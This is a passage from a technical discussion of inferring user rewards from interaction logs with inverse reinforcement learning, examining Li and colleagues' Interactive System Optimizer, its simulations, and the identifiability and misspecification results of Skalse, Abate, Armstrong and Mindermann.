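In line 7 of the pharmacy example, a user has just clicked on the chain's link, so the system's state is "results page, click". Suppose the designer could send the user to the chain's home page, to a store finder or directly to the branch page, which shows the hours and has a reward of 1. The other two pages have no reward of their own. Under the user's policy, 30% of people who see the home page go to the branch page next, as do 60% of people who see the store finder. With a discount factor of 0.9, the home page has a value of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the store finder 0.54 and the branch page 1. The optimizer therefore picks the branch page if it is available. If the query doesn't show which branch the user means, the system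 can't send the user directly to that page, and the store finder is the best choice.

Li and colleagues assume that after the release, users adjust until their behaviour is optimal for the new system. If people learn to use the store finder and 90% of them now reach the branch page, its value rises to 0.81. The rounds continue until neither the system nor the users' behaviour changes.

With the true reward there is good reason to expect this to work. Suppose the process has stopped changing. The system then answers every action with the most valuable page available, and the user takes the best action given those answers, so the value of each page satisfies

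$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_a \max_{s'} V(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the pages that the designer allows after action $a$ on page $s$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, this equation has exactly one solution, which is the best that any system and user could achieve together. The argument only holds if the optimizer improves the response to every action, including those that users don't currently take.

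An inferred reward has no such guarantee. Line 3 makes this worse by calculating the user's policy from $r$ instead of taking it from the log, which records what users actually did. If the inferred reward is wrong, the optimizer's prediction of what users will do is also wrong.

### A simulated system with 64 states

Li and colleagues tested the optimizer on simulated systems with 64 states and four user actions. In each system, they gave a random 25% of the states a reward of 1 and the rest 0. They fixed which states could follow each action, and the optimizer could change only the probabilities of those states. They tried 2, 8 and 32 possible next states per action, with 40 random systems for each.

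In every round, Li and colleagues generated 15,000 sessions of 30 to 40 steps for each kind of user behaviour. Some logs came entirely from optimal users. In others, 20% or 60% of the sessions were adversarial, meaning the simulated user always took the action an optimal user would be least likely to take. In a third group, all the users were basically optimal but had a 20% or 60% chance of failing to take the best action at a given step. They inferred rewards from all the logs with maximum entropy IRL, and also ran the optimizer with the true rewards for comparison.

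The table gives the values before the first round and after the last (round 90 or 120):

| | 32 next states | 8 next states | 2 next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial system | 1.50 | 1.98 | 2.92 |
| Optimized with the true rewards | 4.21 | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Logs of optimal users | 2.45 | 4.04 | 3.86 |
| 20% adversarial sessions | 2.52 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| 60% adversarial sessions | 1.92 | 3.41 | 3.71 |
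| 20% noise in actions | 2.40 | 4.06 | 3.90 |
| 60% noise in actions | 1.96 | 3.83 | 3.72 |

All the increases over the initial value are statistically significant. The paper's "improvement" column gives the final value as a percentage of the initial one, so the 281% for true rewards with 32 next states is a gain of 181%, from 1.50 to 4.21. *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, wrongly treats this percentage as the gain when it reports a "173% improvement" for 8 next states and 60% adversarial sessions. The value rose from 1.98 to 3.41, a gain of 72%.

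It is more useful to compare the gain from the inferred rewards with the gain possible when the true rewards are known. With 8 next states, redesigning the system with the true rewards raised the value by 2.23, and using the rewards inferred from the logs raised it by 2.06, or 92% as much. The share was 81% with 2 next states but only 35% with 32, even though every user in the logs behaved optimally.

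Even when imperfect users produced the log, the final values measure what an optimal user would get from the redesigned system. The 3.41 for 60% adversarial sessions therefore means that a system designed from that log would serve optimal users fairly well. It doesn't measure the satisfaction of the people who produced the log, who in most sessions were steering away from what they wanted.

It is odd that such a log helps at all, and part of the gain may not come from inferring what users want. The initial systems respond at random, which limits even a perfect user's control, and optimization removes much of that randomness. Suppose a page has two actions, and each leads with equal probability to a good page or a bad one. The user gets a good page half the time, whatever they do. If the designer instead tosses a coin once for each action to fix which page it always leads to, there is a 75%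 chance that at least one action leads to a good page, and a user who knows the system will take it. The expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although the designer has learned nothing about the user. A run that optimized for a meaningless reward function would show how much of the gain comes from this effect, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

The simulated users also collect a reward each time they visit a rewarded state. No state is worth more than 1, so a value of 4.21 means they collect several rewards. But someone who wants a pharmacy's opening hours gets very little from seeing them again.

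Finally, every state in this simulation had its own feature, so the inferred reward was just a table of 64 numbers. The simulation therefore can't show whether an inferred reward carries over to pages nobody has seen, which was one of the main reasons to infer a reward.

### Why inference got worse over the rounds

With inferred rewards, a designer allowed 32 next states did worse than one allowed fewer, although more freedom would be expected to help. Li and colleagues give two reasons. More connections make more trajectories possible, and they say maximum entropy IRL can't handle so many. They also found that sessions became more alike with every round, as most of them passed through the same states. The inferred rewards then became less accurate, and the next redesign relied on them.

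The gradient from the previous section helps explain this. The method adjusts each state's weight by the difference between observed and predicted visits. Suppose the first redesign stops sending anyone to a state that users would have liked. The next log contains no visits to it, and the model predicts none, because the new $T$ doesn't lead there. The difference is zero, so the log can't correct the state's weight. Similarly, when all four actions on a page lead to the same state, users end up there whatever they prefer, so their choice provides no evidence about that state.

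How quickly this happens depends on how much freedom the optimizer has. Suppose it assigns the highest values to four of the 64 states. If each action has 32 permitted next states, chosen at random, the optimizer can send the user directly to one of those four after 94% of state-action pairs. The figure falls to 42% with 8 permitted next states and 12% with 2. Tighter limits keep users moving through a wider range of states, and their choices continue to provide evidence.

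A designer could address this by fitting all the logs together, using for each session the version of $T$ that was in force at the time. In these simulations each round's inference used new sessions from the current system, but the older sessions were still good evidence because the true reward never changed. The designer could also keep varying the responses for a small share of users, though this would make the system somewhat worse for them.

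### A simulation with neural networks

Li and colleagues also ran the optimizer on the simulated system they had used for adversarial IRL, whose states were lists of 50 numbers. Separate neural networks represented the user's policy, the system and the reward. Training was slow, so they ran only three rounds on five random initial systems. They measured the average true reward over 1,000 sessions in which the simulated users behaved optimally.

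People find it hard to cope with abrupt changes to a system they know, so here the optimizer paid a penalty for moving away from the initial system:

$$\lambda \, D_{KL}(T_{\text{opt}} \,\|\, T_{\text{init}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They tried $\lambda$ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

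In the first experiments the true reward was a simple formula, the average of the squared features. When the optimizer used this reward, a smaller penalty led to higher returns. The system also improved with the learned reward, but at the two smaller penalties it was behind the true-reward version after two rounds. At a penalty of 0.1 the true reward no longer had this advantage, and Li and colleagues suspect that such a large penalty disturbed the training. The system still improved when they replaced the simulated users' real policy with one learned from the sessions, so a company would need real people only to produce the log.

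However, the formula is fairly easy to optimize, because a system can get a higher reward just by producing states with larger numbers. Even a rough estimate of the reward would therefore move the optimizer in the right direction.

In the other experiments the true reward was a neural network with random parameters, which has no simple pattern to discover. The optimizer still made large gains with the true reward, but the gains with learned rewards were much smaller, and in some runs the average return fell after the first round. Li and colleagues think this happened because the initial systems responded at random, so the first sessions contained little useful evidence about the reward. They add that real preferences are unlikely to be random and that companies test a system before they release it.

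That is a fair defence of the starting conditions, but the drop would be a serious problem for a real company. The researchers could see it because they knew the true reward. A company would have only the inferred reward, which the optimizer had just maximised, so the new version would probably look like an improvement by that measure. The company would need independent evidence of satisfaction, such as ratings from a sample of users, to find out that it had made the product worse.

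### Users with different goals

In all of these simulations, every user of a given system had the same reward function, and it stayed the same in every round. The museum data suggest that real users differ. Li and colleagues had 4,694 usable sessions, 3,559 by adults and 1,135 by children, and they inferred a separate set of weights for each group:

| Topic | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.36 | 1.50 |
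| Appearance | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Death | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Architecture | −0.71 | 0.27 |

The weights suggest that children are more curious about scary things. The paper gives no margins of error, and these weights have the same interpretation problems as the article weight on the help site. But if the differences are real, a single reward function would serve the children badly. Adults account for 76% of the sessions, so a museum that redesigned its displays based on the combined log would probably steer everyone away from architecture.

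Li and colleagues propose either inferring a reward for each group, as they did here, or including information about the user in the state. Grouping requires someone to define the groups in advance, and a search engine often doesn't know a user's age. The 2020 paper suggests the second option as future work. Including user information in the state would add to the limits on $T$, since a redesign can change the next page but not the user's age.

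### Scale and the lack of tests with real users

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the optimizer may be hard to scale. In the system's MDP, every page that the system could show next is a separate action. A search engine that ranks ten results from 100 candidates has more than $10^{19}$ possible pages, compared with at most 32 in the simulation. The optimizer may also need too many rounds. With the true rewards and 2 or 8 next states, the value levelled off after about 20 rounds. For a real product, that would mean about 20 redesigns, each followed by a wait while users got used to the new version.

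There appears to be no published test of the optimizer with real users. Li's thesis, which includes the same simulations, describes the optimizer as "more like a theoretical guideline" and then applies the general idea of a learned reward to dialogue systems. One experiment used a reward learned from film dialogue to train a model that writes replies. On a scale from 0 to 2, crowd workers gave its replies an average rating of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for a standard model and 0.53 for a model trained adversarially to imitate the dialogue, without a separate reward model. In direct comparisons, workers preferred the learned-reward model's reply in 36% of cases and the adversarial model's in 27%, and had no preference in the rest.

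Those ratings came from people reading single replies to lines from films. None of them had used the system, and the reward wasn't inferred from a log of their own behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether a redesign based on inferred satisfaction makes users more satisfied. The later chapters, on systems that complete tasks such as bookings, rely on simulated users or on recorded conversations between people. Li still answers "Yes" when asking whether objectives recovered from user interactions can be used to optimize interactive systems. The results support that answer for simulated users with one fixed goal. Li also warns that the logs of real systems are likely to be "noisy and suboptimal", which makes it harder to recover a reward.

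## What it means to assume that users act optimally

A log is suboptimal only by comparison with what an optimal user would have done. In inverse reinforcement learning, optimal users meet five conditions:

- They know how the system responds. The method works out their best action from the real transition distribution $T$, as if they knew the odds of every click.
- They look far enough ahead. They count every later reward in the session, and each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor $\gamma$.
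- They choose the best action, given all this.
- They share one goal.
- They keep that goal for as long as the log runs.

The person in the pharmacy example probably did not meet the first condition. They clicked the chain's link expecting their branch's hours and got a home page instead. An analyst who assumes they knew where the link led can explain the click only by assigning some value to the home page or to a page beyond it.

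The assumption that users look ahead is also a strong one because it requires them to discount rewards by the same factor, $\gamma$, for each step of delay. Suppose a user can have a quick answer worth 1 at one step or a full article worth 1.6 at the next. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the article is worth 1.44 times as much as the answer from any distance, so the user always prefers it. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, for example by dividing a reward by one plus the number of steps they have to wait. Such a user prefers the article when the quick answer is five steps away (1.6/7 = 0.23 against 1/6 = 0.17), but takes the quick answer once it is on the screen (1 against 1.6/2 = 0.8). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that for people like this, inverse reinforcement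 learning generally can't recover enough of the reward to identify their best policy.

### The seven assumptions behind the optimizer

Li and colleagues list seven assumptions, three about the system and four about its users:

| | About | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | It aims to improve the user's experience, giving more utility for less effort. |
| 2 | System | It already has some value for users, and the designer can improve it gradually. |
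| 3 | System | The designer can change it, but users must still take some obligatory steps. |
| 4 | Users | They have a reason to continue if they are getting some value. |
| 5 | Users | They have roughly the same notion of utility. |
| 6 | Users | They try to maximise their utility. |
| 7 | Users | They need not give feedback, but their actions are implicit signs of satisfaction or frustration. |

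This list does not assume that users know the system, have foresight or keep a stable goal. Li and colleagues introduce the first two assumptions when they restate assumptions 5 and 6 in the language of reinforcement learning, where the user becomes an "optimal agent". This is stronger than assuming that users try to maximise utility, because a person can try hard and still misjudge a link. The simulations also kept the user's goal fixed.

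Assumption 4 is that users who get value have a reason to continue. Li and colleagues infer the reverse, that users who continue are to some extent satisfied. Their introduction undermines this inference, because it describes users as stopping when they are "either satisfied or frustrated". The inference is also hard to reconcile with assumption 1, since a system that saves effort will often have shorter sessions.

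Even an optimal user may keep using a system that has not satisfied them. Suppose someone has opened three pages and found nothing. The next page has an even chance of containing the answer, which is worth 1, and the effort of opening it subtracts 0.2. Leaving is worth 0. Continuing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3, so an optimal user continues despite having received no value so far. Continued use is therefore evidence of what people expect to get from a system, and those expectations may be wrong.

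To justify assumption 6, Li and colleagues write that studies in behavioural economics support the view that people intend to maximise expected utility, or to minimise expected cost and effort. They cite an article on economics and search by the economist Hal Varian, an article on rational choice theory, and a dictionary of economics. They add that researchers have successfully used a similar principle in robotics and in studies of behaviour on the web, including economic models of search.

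The assumption is partly reasonable, because queries and clicks take time and people don't usually spend it on pages they expect to be useless. But this supports only a general tendency, and the method needs a precise rule. Behavioural economics is also an odd field to cite, because much of it documents systematic departures from utility maximisation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) mention that behavioural economics has criticised economists' practice of inferring preferences from choices. They accept that the practice is often a reasonable approximation, but point out that people who fail at something achievable did not necessarily want to fail.

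### Three behavioural models

Li and colleagues do allow for some noise, and call the resulting behaviour "approximately rational". What counts as noise depends on the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name three models as the most common. Two of them use the optimal value of an action, which is the total reward a user can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing perfectly from then on:

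$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Under exact optimality, users take only the actions with the highest value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{only if} \quad a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

Under Boltzmann rationality, they take better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

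When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they approach exact optimality. Under causal entropy maximisation, users maximise reward plus a bonus for unpredictability:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the user's choice and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. The solution is the Boltzmann rule with $\beta$ replaced by $1/\alpha$ and $Q^*$ replaced by the value from maximum causal entropy IRL, which uses a softened maximum over later actions.

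Researchers sometimes use the name "Boltzmann-rational" for both kinds of noisy user, but the two can behave quite differently. Suppose a site has two links. Guided help leads to a page with two buttons, and either one brings up an answer worth 0.8. Advanced search also leads to two buttons, but one brings up a better answer, worth 1, and the other wastes the user's time, which is worth −1. With no discounting and with $\beta$ and $\alpha$ both set to 1, the models predict:

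| Behavioural model | Users who choose advanced search | Of those, users who press the right button |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann rationality | 55% | 88% |
| Causal entropy maximisation | 41% | 88% |

The Boltzmann user presses the wrong button 12% of the time, so advanced search is worth only 0.76 to them on average, less than guided help. They still slightly prefer advanced search because their choices are based on $Q^*$, which is calculated as if they will make no mistakes later.

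A user who follows the causal entropy model prefers guided help, where it doesn't matter which button they press. Skalse and Abate (2024) suggest in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this preference makes the model a plausible account of people with limited reasoning ability. Their example is a traveller who takes a direct train because they might miss a connection on the slightly faster route.

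Exact optimality permits no mistakes, only a free choice among equally good actions. The Boltzmann model permits random slips, which are rarer the worse they are, but the best action is always the most common one. Causal entropy maximisation also permits people to choose an inferior action most of the time, if that leaves them less to get wrong. None of the three accounts for a user who consistently misunderstands what a button does. Skalse and Abate regard all three as much simpler than the real relationship between preferences and behaviour.

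### What perfect behaviour leaves open

Even if users met all five conditions, the log would not determine their reward function. Any constant reward function, including zero, would fit it. If every step gives a reward of $c$, a session that never ends has a discounted return of $c/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the user does, so every action is optimal.

Because real sessions end, adding a constant to the reward for every page can change the optimal policy. If the reward after leaving is 0, a user who earns 1 per page should stay forever, while a user who earns −1 per page should leave at once. An analyst therefore has to decide what leaving is worth before treating session length as evidence.

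A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Give each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole session, the added terms are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \cdots$$

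The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the session started. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

For example, suppose the pharmacy chain's home page has a potential of 10 and every other page has 0, with $\gamma$ = 0.9. Arriving at the home page now earns an extra 9. Leaving on the next click loses 10, which discounts to 9 on arrival, so the two cancel. Users who loved the home page and hated leaving it would behave exactly like users who felt nothing at either step. This is harmless if the designer only wants to know which policy is best on the present system, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which page satisfied people.

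The cancellation also depends on the discount factor. If the analyst learns the shaped reward with $\gamma$ = 0.9 and then plans with 0.8, arriving at the home page still adds 9 but leaving subtracts only 8, so every route through the page gains a point unrelated to what users want.

Noisy users reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose 70% of users on a page click the first result, 20% reformulate and 10% leave. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta$ = 1, clicking is worth ln(70/20) = 1.25 more than reformulating, which is worth ln(20/10) = 0.69 more than leaving. Perfect users would all click the first result, and the log would contain no evidence about how the other two actions compare. In that case, an analyst can choose any value $\psi(s)$ for each page and then adjust the rewards so that

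$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\psi(s')\big] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality for the best actions only. The other actions can fall short by any amount.

Skalse and Abate prove that if either noisy model is exactly right, unlimited data would determine how all policies rank on the current system. Even then, the data would not determine how much satisfaction a unit of reward represents. If $\beta$ were 2 instead of 1, the same percentages would imply reward differences half as large.

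### Rewards that agree until the system changes

Correct rankings on the present system are not enough for a designer who plans to change it. Suppose a help button opens an article half the time and a video the other half, after which the session ends. Users know this, and can either press the button or leave, which is worth 0.5. Here are two possible reward functions:

| | Article | Video | Pressing the button now | Pressing it if it always opens the article |
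|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who like articles | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Users who like videos | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both kinds of user value the button at 1 in the current system, so they behave identically under all three models. We couldn't tell them apart however much data we collected from this system. If the designer makes the button always open the article, its value doubles for the first kind of user, but the second kind would do better to leave.

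This example assigns rewards only to pages, as Li and colleagues do. This restriction rules out most potential shaping, because shaped rewards usually depend on the next page as well as the current one, but it doesn't help in this example.

Skalse and Abate prove a much more general result. With any of the three standard models, a reward function learned under one transition distribution may have the wrong optimal policies under another, however slightly the two differ. This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, and small changes produce this error only when rewards are extreme. Suppose the article is worth $1 + X$ and the video $1 - X$, which average 1 for any $X$. If the button now opens the article 51% of the time, pressing it is worth $1 + 0.02X$. Leaving becomes the better choice only if $X$ is below −25, which means the article is worth less than −24 and the video more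 than 26. If the analyst can safely assume that no page is worth more than 2 or less than −2, the value of pressing the button changes by at most 0.02.

The optimizer makes large changes, though, and a limit of 2 doesn't rule out either row of the table. A better remedy is to collect logs from more than one version of the system. If the designer shows some users a button that always opens the article, and they learn what it does, the two groups will start to behave differently. In theory, logs of optimal users under every possible transition distribution would leave only harmless ambiguities, such as the scale of the reward. A website's owner can't try every version, but can try far more than someone who studies taxi drivers can.

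### Separating goals from the way people pursue them

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that more versions can't remove. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and wants to recover both $R$ and $p$.

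Suppose a user always clicks the first result. At least three explanations fit:

- The user likes the first result best and always chooses what they like best.
- The user likes the first result least and always chooses what they like least.
- The user clicks the first result whatever they like, and may not care about any of the results.

The same construction works for any policy. Let $R_\pi$ be 1 for whatever action the person takes in each state and 0 for all others. A planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward produces the observed policy from $R_\pi$, and one that always picks the lowest produces it from $-R_\pi$. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy is compatible with any reward function, including zero.

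Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem. A search user who is indifferent to the results is more plausible than one who is trying to be dissatisfied, because people do click the first result out of habit.

Unusual beliefs can have the same effect as irrationality. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but in both cases she acts rationally on what she believes. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards might help, but Armstrong and Mindermann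 note that people who interpret one another this way are already making large assumptions.

Without any such assumptions, a designer can't be sure that any design is less than half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Suppose that under some reward function the best possible design is worth $D$ more than the worst. If a design falls short of the best by $x$, then with all the signs reversed it falls short by $D - x$, because the best and worst designs swap places. One of these two shortfalls must be at least $D/2$, and behaviour alone can't rule out either sign.

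### Why simpler explanations don't solve the problem

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them.

First, the unwanted explanations are nearly as simple as possible. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour together produce the policy, so they can't be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent planner is just the policy with a short instruction to ignore the reward, and the other two constructions need only a few more lines.

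Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity isn't a reliable way to distinguish what people want from the opposite.

Third, a sensible account of a real person is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also depend on judgments about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures and even within one person.

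The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion only as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated, so any program that reproduces it will be long. The shortest one might well use the person's real goals and habits, and the sensible account would then be about as simple as the unwanted ones. Even so, the reversed version would be only a few characters longer, and could be shorter in a different programming language, so the difference in length is too small to determine whether users like a page or hate it.

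Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Counting the program's running time doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. If only the reward function has to be simple, the simplest choice is zero reward everywhere. The simplest planners, if only the planner has to be simple, are the one that picks the highest immediate reward and the one that picks the lowest. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three constructions, but one could get around this by using the indifferent planner in some states and a different construction in the rest.

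### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that the task can still be done with enough data and a few normative assumptions, which are assumptions that don't come from observation alone. People must share some of these, because they constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. The optimality assumption is a normative assumption, though hardly a minimal one.

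A much weaker assumption is that people choose what they like more often than what they dislike. Few would object to this, and it rules out the reversed explanation, in which people prefer the results they avoid. But it does little to separate habit from preference. Someone who clicks the first result out of habit 90% of the time and makes a real choice the other 10% easily satisfies the assumption, yet most of their clicks carry no information about what they like.

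Assumptions about habit can help if the designer also varies the system. Suppose a page shows links X and Y in random order, and users choose X 70% of the time when it is first and 50% when it is second. Assume that being first adds the same amount, $h$, to the appeal of either link, and that X is otherwise worth $v$ more than Y. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta$ = 1,

$$v + h = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, \qquad v - h = \ln(0.5/0.5) = 0,$$

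so $v$ and $h$ are both about 0.42. If X had always come first, an analyst who ignored position would have credited all 0.85 to the link itself.

The calculation narrows the possibilities a lot, but it doesn't establish that $h$ is only habit. Users may be glad not to have to read further down the page, in which case $h$ is part of their satisfaction and the designer should count it. The log would be the same in both cases, so asking users might help, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values.

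Another approach is to state the assumptions and accept a range of answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers people who maximise utility but for whom attention takes effort. It derives a set of linear inequalities that hold if, and only if, people's choices in several environments are consistent with this assumption. If the inequalities fail, the analyst knows that the assumption is wrong. Maximum entropy IRL doesn't offer this check, because it finds weights for almost any log. If the inequalities hold, people might still be acting for other reasons, but the analyst gets a set of utilities and attention costs that fit their choices. A designer could then make the changes that are improvements under every utility in the set, and test the rest on a small group of users first.

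## How errors in the behavioural model distort the inferred reward

Maximum entropy IRL finds weights for almost any log, so a mistake about how users behave usually produces a wrong reward without warning. Suppose the help site adds autoplay. Users still choose to open an article in 40% of sessions, but in half of the other sessions the site opens one by itself. The log now records an open article in 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 70% of sessions. An analyst who treats every opening as the user's choice infers a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.85, although the same users had a weight of −0.41 before autoplay.

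More data won't help, because a million sessions would also show 70%. Acting on the result makes the error worse. A weight of +0.85 seems to justify opening more articles automatically. If autoplay then opens one in 90% of the sessions where the user doesn't open one themselves, the log will show 94% and the weight will rise to +2.75, even though users' preferences haven't changed.

The error disappears if the log records autoplay as the system's action. The analyst then counts 40 choices to open an article against 60 choices not to, and gets −0.41 again. If the log doesn't show this but the analyst knows the autoplay rate, they can solve $p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.70$ for $p$, the share of users who chose an article, which also gives 40%.

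Both corrections assume that users choose as if autoplay didn't exist. Users who know about it also know that declining an article leaves a 50% chance of getting one anyway. Their choice then changes the expected reward by only half the article's weight, so the same 40% implies a weight of −0.81. The weight has the right sign in both cases, but its size depends on what users believe about the system.

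### Random noise does less damage

Now suppose there is no autoplay, but users toss a coin in 20% of sessions and choose normally in the rest. They open an article in 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 42% of sessions, which gives a weight of −0.32. If 60% of the sessions are coin tosses, the weight is −0.16. Both options are equally likely in a toss, so the tosses pull the weight towards zero without changing its sign. This fits the simulations of the Interactive System Optimizer, where 20% noise in users' actions made little difference to the final system.

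If the noise follows the Boltzmann model, a person who is more or less random than the analyst assumes behaves just like someone with a rescaled reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Every weight is then off by the same factor, so all comparisons between designs stay the same.

Coin tosses shrink large weights more than small ones, which can upset comparisons. Suppose a page offers a quick answer, a map and a phone number, and users decide on each separately:

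| | True weight | Users who would choose it | Share in the log with 20% coin tosses | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 2.94 | 95% | 86% | 1.82 |
| Map | 1.39 | 80% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Phone number | 1.39 | 80% | 74% | 1.05 |

The true value of the answer is higher than that of the map and phone number together (2.94 against 2.77), but the inferred weights reverse this order (1.82 against 2.09). A designer using the inferred weights would still include all three items if there were room, since every weight has the correct sign, but would wrongly choose the map and phone number over the answer if there were room only for one or the other.

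### What each model can withstand

Skalse and Abate made this difference precise in 2023. Let $g$ be the rule that really turns users' reward function $R^*$ into behaviour, and let $f$ be the rule that the analyst assumes. With unlimited data, the analyst observes the policy $g(R^*)$ and settles on a reward function $R_H$ that would explain it under the assumed rule:

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The assumed rule $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if every $R_H$ the analyst could infer is close enough to $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ gives good enough results when it is correct, and that users never behave in a way that $f$ rules out.

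"Close enough" can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies, or that they put all policies in the same order. The designer with room for all three items needs only the best policy. The designer who must leave something out needs the order of the others. Skalse and Abate's results for the three standard models are:

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full order right |
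|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if users take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Causal entropy maximisation | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong $\alpha$ only |

The coin-tossing users meet the Boltzmann condition for the best policies, because the better option is still the more common one. Autoplay violates the condition, because an open article is the most common outcome in the log even though most users don't choose it.

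The Boltzmann model is so limited in the last column because the order of policies depends on the relative sizes of the weights. A wrong $\beta$ multiplies all the weights by the same number, which leaves the order of policies unchanged, while other errors change the weights' proportions. Skalse and Abate add that the true $\beta$ may depend on the reward function, as long as the same $\beta$ applies to every page. For example, people could be more careful when more is at stake.

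An analyst who assumes that users are exactly optimal treats the actions they take as the complete list of best actions. If users skip a best action or take a worse one, that list is wrong. Even when users are optimal, the analyst can't recover the full ranking of actions, because users' behaviour doesn't show how the inferior actions compare.

### A slightly wrong discount factor or transition distribution

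These guarantees require the analyst to know the discount factor and the transition distribution. If either is wrong, none of the three models can guarantee that the inferred reward has even the right optimal policies. In the earlier example of the pharmacy chain's home page, shaping that cancels at $\gamma$ = 0.9 leaves an extra point at 0.8. The proof covers any behavioural model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, which should include nearly every model with exponential discounting.

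This is a problem in practice because nobody knows the discount factor of a site's users. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary fairly widely. In 2023 they wrote that with a small error in $\gamma$, the learned order of policies would "presumably" be similar to the true one, but in 2024 they proved that this is not guaranteed.

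To measure how wrong a reward function is, they use a distance called STARC:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|} \right\|$$

Here $c(R)$ is the smallest reward function that differs from $R$ only by potential shaping or by moving reward between possible next pages without changing the average. Dividing by its length removes differences of scale. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The autoplay error produces a distance of 1 if we consider only the choice about articles. A small distance also limits how much true reward a designer can lose by optimising the wrong function.

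The 2024 theorems show that if $\gamma$ or $T$ is wrong by any amount, the analyst can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated reward functions. Although 0.5 is a very large error, by their formula it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while unrelated reward functions are at 90 degrees and 0.71 apart.

Even a small error in $\gamma$ can distort the inferred reward by any amount, because the log places no limit on potential shaping. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.90 and the analyst plans with 0.89. A potential of $x$ on the home page then leaves a spare reward of $0.01x$. If $x$ is 100, the spare reward is 1, as much as the reward for finding the opening hours. If $x$ is 10,000, the spare reward is 100, which outweighs everything else on the site. The reward functions for all values of $x$ lead to the same behaviour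 at 0.90, so the log can't rule any of them out.

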